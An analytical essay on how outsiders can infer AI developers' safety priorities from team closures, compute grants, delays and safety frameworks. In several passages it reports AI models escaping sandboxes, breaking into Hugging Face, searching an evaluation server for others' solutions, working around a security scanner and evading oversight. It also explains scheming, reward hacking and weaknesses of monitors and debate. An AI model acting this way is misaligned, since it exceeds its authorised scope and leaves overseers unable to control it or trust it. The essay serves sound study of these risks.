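# Inferring AI developers' safety priorities from their teams, grants and staff departures

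## What counts as a failure-mode priority

In AI safety, a failure mode is a specific way an AI system could cause serious harm, such as by pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. The companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish documents about the failure modes that worry them. They also open and close teams, fund research and sometimes hold back products, and outsiders try to infer from these choices which failures a company puts first. How much they can infer depends on what "first" means, and an episode at OpenAI shows the difficulty.

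On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that humans "won't be able to reliably supervise" such systems, so existing training methods would not carry over to them, and the outcome could be human extinction. The company gave itself four years to solve the problem and pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team no longer existed ten months later, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*.

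Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, published a quick interpretation of the team's closure: OpenAI had apparently stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team and resigned that week, gave this some support when he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's own explanation, which Engadget reported alongside Leike's, was that it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts".

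Other explanations fit the same event. OpenAI may have feared uncontrollable superintelligence as much as ever but wanted the compute even more for something else. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised share. Or perhaps the company had no single view that could change, since Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with its leaders about "core priorities". OpenAI may also have thought ordinary research groups were better placed to do the work. It gave a similar explanation when it broke up its robotics team in November 2026. That explanation is easy to believe because the company had concluded that its general-purpose models could handle robotics tasks without a separate organisation, as Ryan reported in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*. The missing compute makes this explanation harder to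 believe for Superalignment, but it doesn't weaken the others.

### The failure modes

The Superalignment announcement gave the team one problem, which was keeping AI systems much smarter than humans aligned with human intent. OpenAI left misuse, disinformation, bias and economic disruption to other staff, so the team's end is not direct evidence about the priority of those risks. Comparisons between companies therefore need to look at specific failure modes rather than "safety" as a whole.

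A model is *scheming* when it pursues unintended goals and hides this from the people who oversee it. For example, a model might behave well in every test because it recognises the tests, then sabotage its developers' work afterwards. Apollo Research, one of four outside assessors that OpenAI signed up in November 2026, will examine whether OpenAI's models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI had raised the idea in a 2023 footnote, which said that the assumption that models cannot detect and undermine supervision during training might break down.

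*Reward hacking* occurs when a model scores well on its training signal or test without doing what that signal or test was meant to measure. This can happen without the model having a hidden purpose. For example, a coding agent told to fix a program might rewrite the test so that the broken program passes.

Another failure is that *humans cannot check the model's work*. For example, a reviewer might approve a long proof with a flaw she has no way to find. Research on this problem is called scalable oversight, or "amplified oversight" at Google DeepMind, where much of the work uses debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a weaker judge. Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe a weakness of this method in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard ones, and the honest opponent then cannot tell which of them contains the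 error. Google DeepMind's researchers also found that evidence gathered by an AI helped human raters check facts, but that adding the AI's reasoning and stated confidence could make the raters trust it too much and become less accurate.

*Acting outside authorised scope* is the failure for which the companies have the clearest examples. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI had told to post its results on a benchmark only to Slack, the workplace chat service. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the sealed environment it was running in, and published the results on GitHub, as the benchmark's own instructions asked. It had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one, so its behaviour can be explained without a secret goal.

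In *misuse*, a person intends the harm and uses a model to carry it out. For example, someone without the training to make a pathogen might get the missing help from a model, or a criminal might set an agent to break into a hospital's network. In *loss of control*, humans can no longer correct, contain or shut down a system. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that misuse depends on the safeguards around a model and how developers test them, while loss of control depends on how carefully developers train the model, how well they can see inside it and whether they will hold it back.

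The last failure mode is *AI speeding up its own development*, in which models do more and more of the research behind their successors until capabilities exceed the means of checking them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Shah and Farquhar treat this as separate from misalignment, though they acknowledge overlaps. That seems right, since perfectly obedient models could speed up research too. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, go further and argue that even a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. The Greek site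 InfoCom reported their statement in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

A single incident can involve more than one failure mode. In another run, OpenAI's long-task model searched the evaluation server for other systems' private solutions and worked around a security scanner that blocked it. This was both attempted reward hacking and a breach of scope. It was not scheming, at least by the definition above, because the model openly told the user what it was doing. If a company then spends money on a better monitor, it could be responding to either failure or both.

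### Why long tasks matter

Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt on what it can measure, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. A person can often notice a cheat by reading an attempt that is a single paragraph. Several things get worse when the attempt is two days of work by an agent with tools.

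AI agents can now cheat over many steps, making a harmless-looking move one day that sets up an unearned score the next. Google DeepMind's researchers have studied a remedy called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which rewards each step according to the overseer's judgement at that moment and ignores later results. The agent then gains nothing by setting up a trick, even one the overseer would have missed. It can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can foresee their benefit, so some good plans go unrewarded.

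Training on hard tasks also favours persistence, since an attempt that stops at the first obstacle usually gets no reward. OpenAI's earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a sandbox limit, whereas the long-task model often kept trying. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, which can likewise lead them to exceed their scope. Long runs are harder to check too, because controls that approve or block one action at a time miss a harmful sequence of acceptable-looking steps. OpenAI responded with a monitor that follows the whole task.

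The link to scheming is the weakest of the four. Training that punishes the misbehaviour graders catch will tend to leave the misbehaviour they miss, and a longer task leaves more room for a concealed plan. But rewards for tasks that last hours or days mostly teach a model to pursue a high score on the current task, whereas scheming also requires a hidden goal that persists from one task to the next. Harder tasks may even help overseers. Shah and Farquhar argue that when a task demands a lot of reasoning, a model has to write that reasoning out in its chain of thought, where a monitor can read it.

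OpenAI now singles out this stage of development. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Misuse depends less on the training method, because the intention comes from the user. AI research by AI does depend on long tasks, but through the model's success at them, since a model that can work alone for days can do more of the research.

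### Three meanings of priority

People use "priority" to mean three different things, and often switch between them within an argument. The first is concern, which is a company's belief that one failure is more likely or worse than the others. The second is allocation, which is assigning the next researcher it hires or the next block of compute it frees to work on a failure. The third is sacrifice, which is giving up time or revenue to prevent a failure.

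Developers' concern about a failure combines how likely they think it is with how bad it would be, and the likeliest failure may not be the worst. AI agents already exceed their instructions, mostly with small consequences, while a model that can scheme competently may not exist yet but could do far more damage. Published lists of risks seldom rank them. Amodei (2026) names loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption as risks in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but does not rank them there.

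A developer's allocation of resources does not match its concerns when the worst problem is also the least tractable. Shah and Farquhar say of tests for misalignment that a given project is usually "either important or tractable, but not both". In their view, a test that a deceptive model could not fool would be hugely important but looks very intractable, so their team has built tests that might catch early and clumsy schemers. An outsider who counted projects would underrate how much the team worries about competent schemers. Allocation also includes where a developer puts additional resources, which current totals can hide. A company with three hundred people on misuse and ten on scheming may still assign its next twenty people to scheming.

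A developer gives up less by reassigning staff than by delaying a launch. Anthropic did both in November 2026. More than a hundred employees were moving to safety work, according to Constantin's *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). That is around 2 per cent of a staff of somewhat over 5,000, an estimate based on share prospectus figures in Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*: Anthropic took in $6.6 million per employee over twelve months and $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The company also put off pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, though smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The delay is still a real sacrifice, but it is hard to assign to one failure mode because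 Amodei gave both security and alignment as reasons.

The gap between concern and sacrifice is widest for AI that speeds up its own development. Amodei wants legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people. Anthropic's first step is to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks this is absurdly little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a critical reading of the prospectus, concludes that "closing the loop" of self-improvement is the company's core business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, Anthropic is funding the kind of self-improvement it wants the law to slow down.

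That alone does not prove the concern insincere. A company convinced that its competitors will go ahead regardless may see little use in stopping alone, and Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and a "first small step". He also claims more broadly that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts this for some decisions and denies it for others, which is roughly what one would expect if a company's willingness to make sacrifices depends on how much it would lose.

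OpenAI has interrupted its work over a different failure from the superintelligence risk it publicised in 2023. In September 2026, a model in training got past network restrictions and gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The stop was a response to an agent acting outside its authorised scope, and OpenAI could have ordered it without believing in superintelligence. OpenAI also writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it can meet its safety standards.

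### Three developers, and the views inside them

OpenAI remains privately held, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees its safety decisions. Its revenue was about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI реорганизовала подразделение робототехники и перевела сотрудников в другие отделы*, an article on the Russian trade site Sostav. Anthropic, which makes Claude and has had higher recent revenue than OpenAI, is a public benefit corporation (a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit). It listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, and seven founders together control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, is Google's AI laboratory and so belongs to Alphabet, whose advertising and cloud businesses can cover its costs.

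None of the three developers has a single set of priorities. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, as Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* notes, but on Mowshowitz's reading the founders and employees together can overrule it. The first of the 88 risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus is that its models have behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", but Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in the same document. A prospectus has to inform investors and protect the company from lawsuits, so the order of its risk factors is poor evidence of what a founder or an alignment researcher fears most.

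OpenAI's Altman has told staff to drop "side quests" as the company moves compute between projects and prepares for a possible listing in early 2027. Product leaders and safety researchers can interpret that instruction very differently. In autumn 2026 the company fired three safety researchers who had raised concerns about new model designs that might be harder to understand or control. OpenAI says they broke clear policies on sensitive information; they dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI's research leaders say they agree with the three that keeping models open to monitoring requires an industry-wide commitment. Both sides may well fear the same failure but disagree about how much secrecy to give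 up to prevent it.

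## How far a company's behaviour can reveal its priorities

Outsiders who infer a company's priorities from its conduct are using what economists call revealed preference. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed that economists stop speculating about people's minds and define preferences by choices alone. He wanted to "start anew" without "the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, 2006). For example, a shopper who takes a pear when she could have had a plum likes pears at least as much as plums. If her choices are consistent, meaning that she doesn't take the plum on another day when she could have either, an observer can rank her preferences without asking her.

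The method is attractive for studying AI developers because it does not require trusting their documents. On this view, if a company could give a block of compute to either a safety team or a product team and chooses the product team, it prioritises the product over safety.

### Beliefs and options

The economist Amartya Sen criticised this approach in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). The objection most relevant to AI companies is that an observer can infer a preference from a choice only by assuming something about the chooser's beliefs and options.

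People's choices depend on the options they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who declines the last apple in the fruit basket but would have taken it if the basket had also held an orange. Someone who saw only her refusal would conclude that she prefers nothing to an apple, when she was being polite. Similarly, an AI company that refuses to pause training on its own might accept a pause that also bound its competitors. An outsider who saw only the refusal would underestimate how much the company fears what it is building.

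Hausman (2011) argues in *Revealed-Preference Theory* that the preferences economists actually work with are "subjective states that determine choices only in conjunction with beliefs". Choosing between two sweets takes few beliefs, but funding safety research, like choosing a degree, requires guessing where each option leads. Suppose two companies fear scheming equally, but one expects interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) to expose it within two years, while the other thinks the method will never work on large models. The first might hire fifty interpretability researchers and the second none.

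It's also unclear what it means for a company to have a preference. Some philosophers hold that institutions, like machines and plants, have no states of mind, though their behaviour can still follow a pattern of choice. The philosopher Don Ross offers a more useful standard, that revealed preferences are real if they help to explain and predict behaviour. By that standard, "Anthropic puts misuse first" means that this ranking predicts Anthropic's next choices better than other rankings do. Outsiders can test that claim without knowing what anyone at Anthropic privately fears.

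### When a costly act is informative

People often say that actions count for more than words because actions cost something. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when this is true. In his example, an employer faces two kinds of applicant, one worth 1 to the firm and the other worth 2. The employer can't see which kind an applicant is, but can see how much education they have. A unit of education costs the weaker applicant 1 and the stronger applicant a half, counting effort as well as money.

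Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. A weaker applicant who gets the education ends up with 2 − *y*, so she skips it if *y* is more than 1. A stronger applicant ends up with 2 − *y*/2, so he gets it if *y* is less than 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, even though education makes nobody more productive in this example. If the threshold is below 1, everyone gets the education and the employer learns nothing from it.

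The education is informative because it costs one group more than the other. Similarly, an AI company's act is evidence of a priority when the same act would cost more to a company without that priority. Delaying a model might lose any company the same revenue, but a company that fears the model also avoids a danger it cares about, so it loses less overall. Protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft can be very expensive without distinguishing companies that fear misuse from those that don't, because both would pay for it to protect their product.

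Spence distinguishes signals, which a job applicant can change, from indices, which the applicant can't. Google DeepMind's ownership by Alphabet is close to an index. It affects what the laboratory can afford, but its current managers did not choose it to show anything. Spence also notes that applicants may not think of getting an education as signalling, and a company may not think of moving a team that way either.

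The timing of the cost matters too. A 2023 brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes four kinds of costly signal in AI:

- A company *ties its hands* with a public commitment, which costs it something only if it backs out.
- It *sinks costs* at the start, for example by building test facilities.
- It takes on *installment costs*, such as continuing verification of its systems, which it pays later.
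- It pays *reducible costs* at the start but can recover them over time, for example by investing in more interpretable models.

A public commitment is weak evidence of a company's priorities if outsiders can't check whether the company kept it. Safety spending is weaker evidence when it is a reducible cost, meaning one the company can later recoup. If interpretability research also helps a company fix bugs and sell to cautious customers, even a company with little fear of misalignment has a reason to fund it.

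Even a large sacrifice may not distinguish sincere from insincere actors if the eventual prize is big enough. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them. They point out that an aggressive state could feign restraint until it had the advantage, then break its word. Sums that look huge today might also look trivial after an AI-driven economic boom. The analogy with companies is imperfect, because a company faces courts and customers that a dominant state might not. Still, a developer that expects enormous profits from advanced AI could give up some revenue now simply to be trusted later.

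### Teams that exist for legitimacy

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many departments and procedures because the public, the courts and investors expect them, whether or not they help with the work. For example, organisations need safety departments and No Smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, even if nobody enforces the signs. Economic forecasts can reassure investors even if nobody reads them. This is a reason to doubt the assumption, made when inferring priorities from revealed preference, that a company with a safety team has really chosen to do safety work.

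Following such expectations often gets in the way of efficient work, so organisations loosen the connection between their formal structure and what their staff do day to day. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling. Managers then avoid close inspection and rely on confidence and good faith. The problem is worse when outputs are hard to judge, as in schools and research units. Checking whether a research programme will make a future AI system safe is much harder than inspecting a car before buying it.

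Opening a safety team is only weak evidence that a company is doing the work the team is named for, and closing one is only weak evidence that the work has stopped, since the researchers may carry on elsewhere. Closing a team is still stronger evidence about a company's priorities than opening one, because a company that drops a structure people expect exposes itself to accusations of negligence, as OpenAI found when it closed its Superalignment team. Such a company presumably expects something in return, although the closure alone doesn't show what.

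DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argue that organisations in the same field tend to grow alike, even when each is trying to deal rationally with its own problems. If every large developer has a team working on misuse, an observer can learn very little about Anthropic from the fact that it has one. The absence of such a team at a developer would be more informative.

None of this shows that any particular safety team exists only for appearances. Even a company that creates a team for that reason can hire people who do excellent work. Safety researchers publish some of their results, so outsiders can judge at least the published work.

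### Putting numbers on a signal

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a signal by dividing the signal's probability if a claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. An observer updates a belief by multiplying the claim's prior odds by this ratio. The employers in Spence's model do much the same when they revise their beliefs about applicants after each round of hiring.

The numbers in the following example are invented to illustrate the method, and they are not estimates for any company. Suppose an observer gives a probability of 0.5 to the claim that loss of control is a developer's top priority, which is odds of 1 to 1. The developer then closes its team on loss of control. The observer thinks this had a probability of 0.3 if the claim is true and 0.5 if it is false. The ratio is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so the odds fall to 0.6 to 1 and the probability to 0.6/1.6 = 0.375. If the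 observer learns instead that the company refused the team compute, the drop is larger:

| Signal | Probability if loss of control is the top priority | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team closure | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.375 |
| Refused compute | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.167 |
| Both, if independent | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.107 |

The last row multiplies the two ratios. This is valid only if the two events are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false, and events within a company often aren't. Suppose the refusal left the team unable to work, so that closure followed with a probability of 0.8 whatever the company's priorities were. The ratio for the closure is then 0.8/0.8 = 1, so an observer who already knows about the refusal learns nothing from it. The probability should stay at 0.167, and the lower figure of 0.107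 counts the same evidence twice. Adding a resignation over the refused compute, and a news story about the resignation, could count it four times.

The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. Someone who gave the claim a probability of 0.8 before the closure would lower it to about 0.71 and still think the claim probably true. People can therefore agree on how much a closure counts as evidence and still disagree about the company.

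The biggest weakness of this arithmetic is that nobody knows the input probabilities. In Spence's model, an employer eventually finds out how productive each new worker is and can correct mistaken beliefs about education. Outsiders can't look up a company's true priorities afterwards, and they have no large sample of developers with known fears in which to count team closures. I'd call the arithmetic a check on reasoning rather than a measurement, because an observer has to consider how likely the event was if the claim is false.

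### Five other explanations for a choice

Several ordinary features of research and companies can produce the same signals as a priority would. The examples below are hypothetical unless they name a company.

A company might employ forty people on filters against misuse and only four on scheming because work on scheming is less tractable. Shah and Farquhar say that important projects on tests for misalignment are seldom tractable. The company's hiring would be a better signal of its priorities after someone invents a promising test for scheming. If it still hired nobody to use the test, intractability would no longer be much of an excuse.

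How a developer assigns its staff can depend on what outsiders already cover. If a government institute starts testing every major model for help with biological weapons, a developer might move its own biologists to other work even though it is as concerned about biological attacks as before. Developers also have a reason to concentrate on problems that outsiders lack the access to study, such as reward hacking during training runs. A count of OpenAI's staff would also leave out Apollo Research's work under its agreement with OpenAI to look for covert misbehaviour.

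The sizes of a company's safety teams depend partly on who accepts its job offers. Suppose a company wants interpretability and scalable oversight groups equally and tries to hire a leader for each, but only the interpretability candidate accepts. She brings five former students with her, and three years later the company has a large interpretability group and almost nobody on oversight. Its old job advertisements would be better evidence of its intentions than its staff list.

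Internal politics can shrink or expand a team. A team can lose its budget because the executive who protected it lost an argument about something else. It can also grow because outsiders admire it. Meyer and Rowan note that units gain internal power by doing well on ceremonial measures such as prestige.

Internal politics can leave a company with no top priority. Suppose three executives decide by majority vote which risk to address. One ranks scheming first, then misuse, then AI speeding up its own development (self-acceleration). Another ranks misuse first, then self-acceleration, then scheming. The third ranks self-acceleration first, then scheming, then misuse. A majority would then rather work on scheming than misuse, on misuse than self-acceleration, and on self-acceleration than scheming. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, and the winner can depend on the order in which the executives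 compare the options. Priorities can also change over time. Patell and Guest call this problem "type shift" in their discussion of states: a signal that would be credible if the sender's aims were fixed can fail when new people take over or the same people change their minds. A sacrifice that a company made in 2023 may reflect the priorities of someone who has since left.

A developer might keep its best tests for scheming unpublished, because future models trained on web text could learn to recognise them. An outsider would then see few papers on scheming even from the company that works on it hardest. Secrecy can also hide a drop in safety work, as when a team keeps its name and web page after most of its staff have moved to products.

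### Caring about safety and fearing a particular failure

Even if all five of these explanations are ruled out and a company's choice does show that it cares about safety, the choice may not show which failure the company fears. Similarly, Spence notes in a footnote that a signal can be informative about one kind of ability but not another, because signalling costs may vary with only one of them.

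Suppose a careful company would delay a model for extra testing with probability 0.4, and a careless one with probability 0.1. A delay is then good evidence of care, with a likelihood ratio of 4. But if careful companies are equally likely to delay whether they mainly fear misuse or loss of control, the likelihood ratio between those two possibilities is 0.4/0.4 = 1, and the delay should not change anyone's view about which the company fears more.

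Much writing about trust in AI companies concerns danger in general. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage wants developers to be able to show that they and their systems pose no significant danger to third parties. Showing this would be valuable to governments and competitors, but a company could do it without revealing which danger it had worked hardest to prevent.

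A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department in early 2026 shows how easy it is to confuse the two questions. Anthropic refused to build mass surveillance infrastructure or autonomous weapons, and the department designated it a supply chain risk. In *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects*, the newsletter writer Savine thinks the refusal showed a company "willing to bleed for its principles", but complains that Anthropic had abandoned its core safety commitment three days before the dispute became public. The two decisions are easier to reconcile if safety is treated as more than one priority. Anthropic may have been ready to lose revenue over what a customer might do with its models, but not to accept a commitment that could leave it behind less careful developers. The refusal is mainly evidence of concern about misuse, since a company that never worried about losing control of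 a model could have refused too.

### Four tests for a signal

A sacrifice is evidence of a priority if a company without that priority would not have made it. The sacrifice must be large relative to the company's resources, after subtracting any benefits to the company. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and decided not to release it to the public because it could carry out cyberattacks. The company gave up sales to the general public, but it gave selected technology partners access through Project Glasswing, so it sacrificed less than if it had withheld the model entirely.

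An action is better evidence of which failure a company fears if a company that cared equally about safety but feared a different failure would have acted differently. Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview does well on this test. Anthropic gave cyberattacks as its reason, and Project Glasswing fits that reason because it was meant to let defenders prepare before attackers had similar models. Giving defenders a head start would do little about a model that was hiding its own goals. When a company gives only a vague reason, the details of what it does next can be better evidence than the announcement.

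An action is stronger evidence of a company's priorities if the company would have taken it even if nobody outside could ever find out. The decision to withhold Mythos Preview from general release is weaker evidence by this test, because calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises how capable it is. Choices revealed against a company's wishes, through a leak or a court case, are harder to stage, but they can still be presented selectively. For example, a former employee who leaks a budget dispute chooses which documents to pass on.

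*Completeness of the record.* A company's behaviour is better evidence of its priorities if outsiders can also see the choices that would suggest different ones. Developers publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what they found. Anthropic's for Mythos Preview runs to 244 pages, but even a long document may not let readers follow how the company reached its decision. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi examined system cards and similar documents from all three developers and warns that readers are left with "only partial traceability to the decision record" where the steps from a test result to a safety claim break down.

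An incomplete record is especially misleading when outsiders hear mostly about dramatic events. Suppose a company has ten safety teams, and each independently has a 0.3 chance of closing if the company puts safety first and a 0.5 chance if it doesn't. The probability that at least one closes is about 0.97 if the company puts safety first and 0.999 if it doesn't. An outsider who hears only that at least one team has closed therefore learns almost nothing about the company's priorities. To learn more, she needs to know how many stayed open.

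## What the published safety agendas put first

Developers state their priorities in two kinds of document. A safety framework lists the capabilities a developer considers dangerous and the safeguards it will add when a model gains them. A research agenda describes the technical problems the developer wants researchers to solve. Even a sincere developer's priorities can differ between the two, because it may consider a failure very important to study but not know how to write a rule about it.

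### OpenAI's tracked and untracked risks

OpenAI issued version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025, though most of the framework dates from December 2023. It covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Its three *Tracked Categories* are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development.

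Each tracked category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model at Critical creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while still developing it. In biology, for example, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

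Most of the failures related to misalignment are in a lower tier of five *Research Categories*, which OpenAI studies but does not track:

- *Undermining Safeguards* covers deception, collusion with the AI systems that oversee a model, and sabotage. It is the closest match to scheming.
- *Sandbagging* means performing differently on safety tests than in real use.
- *Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* covers surviving, copying itself and resisting shutdown, which are forms of loss of control.
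- *Long-range Autonomy* means carrying out something like a cyberattack from start to finish without human direction.
- *Nuclear and Radiological* is about weapons, so it belongs with misuse.

OpenAI's older framework had a category called Model Autonomy, which the company split in 2025. It kept self-improvement as a tracked category but ranked replication and long-range autonomy lower, saying its account of how they would cause harm was not yet mature enough. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the new version for its stronger emphasis on autonomous replication and on models evading safeguards. OpenAI did describe these dangerous capabilities in more detail than before, but it mainly promised to study them and listed only "potential" responses if a model turned out to have them.

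To be tracked, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Scheming is hard to measure, however severe it is, because a competent schemer would behave well on the test. The tiers therefore don't show how much OpenAI fears each risk, since a company that feared scheming most could apply these criteria honestly and still leave it in the lower tier.

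Misalignment enters the tracked list indirectly, through the cyber category. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, points out that this is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI requires those safeguards before it uses a model with High cyber abilities on a large scale internally, because such a model, with enough autonomy, could get past sandboxes or monitoring. OpenAI could then no longer keep track of the model's other risks.

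A model that reaches High in self-improvement, by contrast, needs only security controls. This is odd, because OpenAI tracks self-improvement partly because it worries that research could speed up until its oversight fails and humans lose control. At Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In September 2026 the company said that "fully autonomous" self-improvement was not yet happening and that nobody should pursue it until it was safe, as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

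OpenAI also dropped persuasion from Version 2, saying it did not meet the company's definition of severe harm. The company now handles it partly through the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. When OpenAI revised that document on 29 October 2026, it made human agency one of five core values, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. It also acknowledged that its current models do not fully follow the new text.

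### OpenAI's turn towards misalignment in 2026

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because the framework no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

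OpenAI had described almost exactly this danger fifteen months earlier, when it wrote about models bypassing sandboxes and monitoring. It may not have broken its own rule, because the rule applies to large-scale internal deployment and a test might not count. But the episode is a good reason not to assume that a company is acting on a risk just because it has described the risk well.

OpenAI then began requiring a new kind of monitoring when it uses reinforcement learning on its most capable models. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. This adds about 20 per cent to the compute bill.

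The rewrite seems to have come later than OpenAI expected. In version 2, the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra as its first model at that level, for cybersecurity, and still linked to the April 2025 update. In November it also rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, as Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's stated expectation was weaker than a promise, and the company did describe stronger safeguards for Astra in the same announcement, but it was apparently still relying on a framework it had called outdated when it reached the new threshold.

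*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, contains the clearest statement about failures during training. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, like those engineers prepare for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI calls this standard an "aspirational north star" and doubts that developers can yet be as rigorous about AI, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before.

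The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines, several of which address a particular failure mode. OpenAI recommends countering reward hacking by cleaning the training data and adjusting graders to penalise cheating instead of rewarding it. It wants developers to address scheming by measuring whether models recognise that they are being tested and setting limits that block a run. It also recommends that automated graders not see the model's chain of thought, because a model punished for suspicious reasoning could learn to stop writing it down, which would leave a monitor with less to read.

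Other guidelines assume that training will sometimes fail to produce a well-behaved model. Developers should attack their own sandboxes with partly trained models to find weaknesses, and store records of agents' actions where no agent can alter them. A live monitor should be able to pause a run automatically. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to how a company uses or sells the finished model.

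By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was training frontier models without live internet access. It also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. The company said it emphasized containment because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm".

Misalignment is much more prominent in these documents than it was in April 2025, but OpenAI treats it separately from the tracked categories. In September the company invited outside organisations to evaluate its models. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists capability tests in the familiar areas of biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement, and separately lists investigations of serious misalignment incidents. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Cases*, OpenAI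 also introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing misalignment and published six cases with it, including invented data and attempts to evade oversight.

The timing suggests that the incidents moved misalignment up OpenAI's agenda. OpenAI may have worried about misalignment long before then and only later learned how to turn that worry into rules, but an observer should not assume that the 2026 documents reflect its priorities in 2025.

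### Anthropic's aims and its dropped pledge

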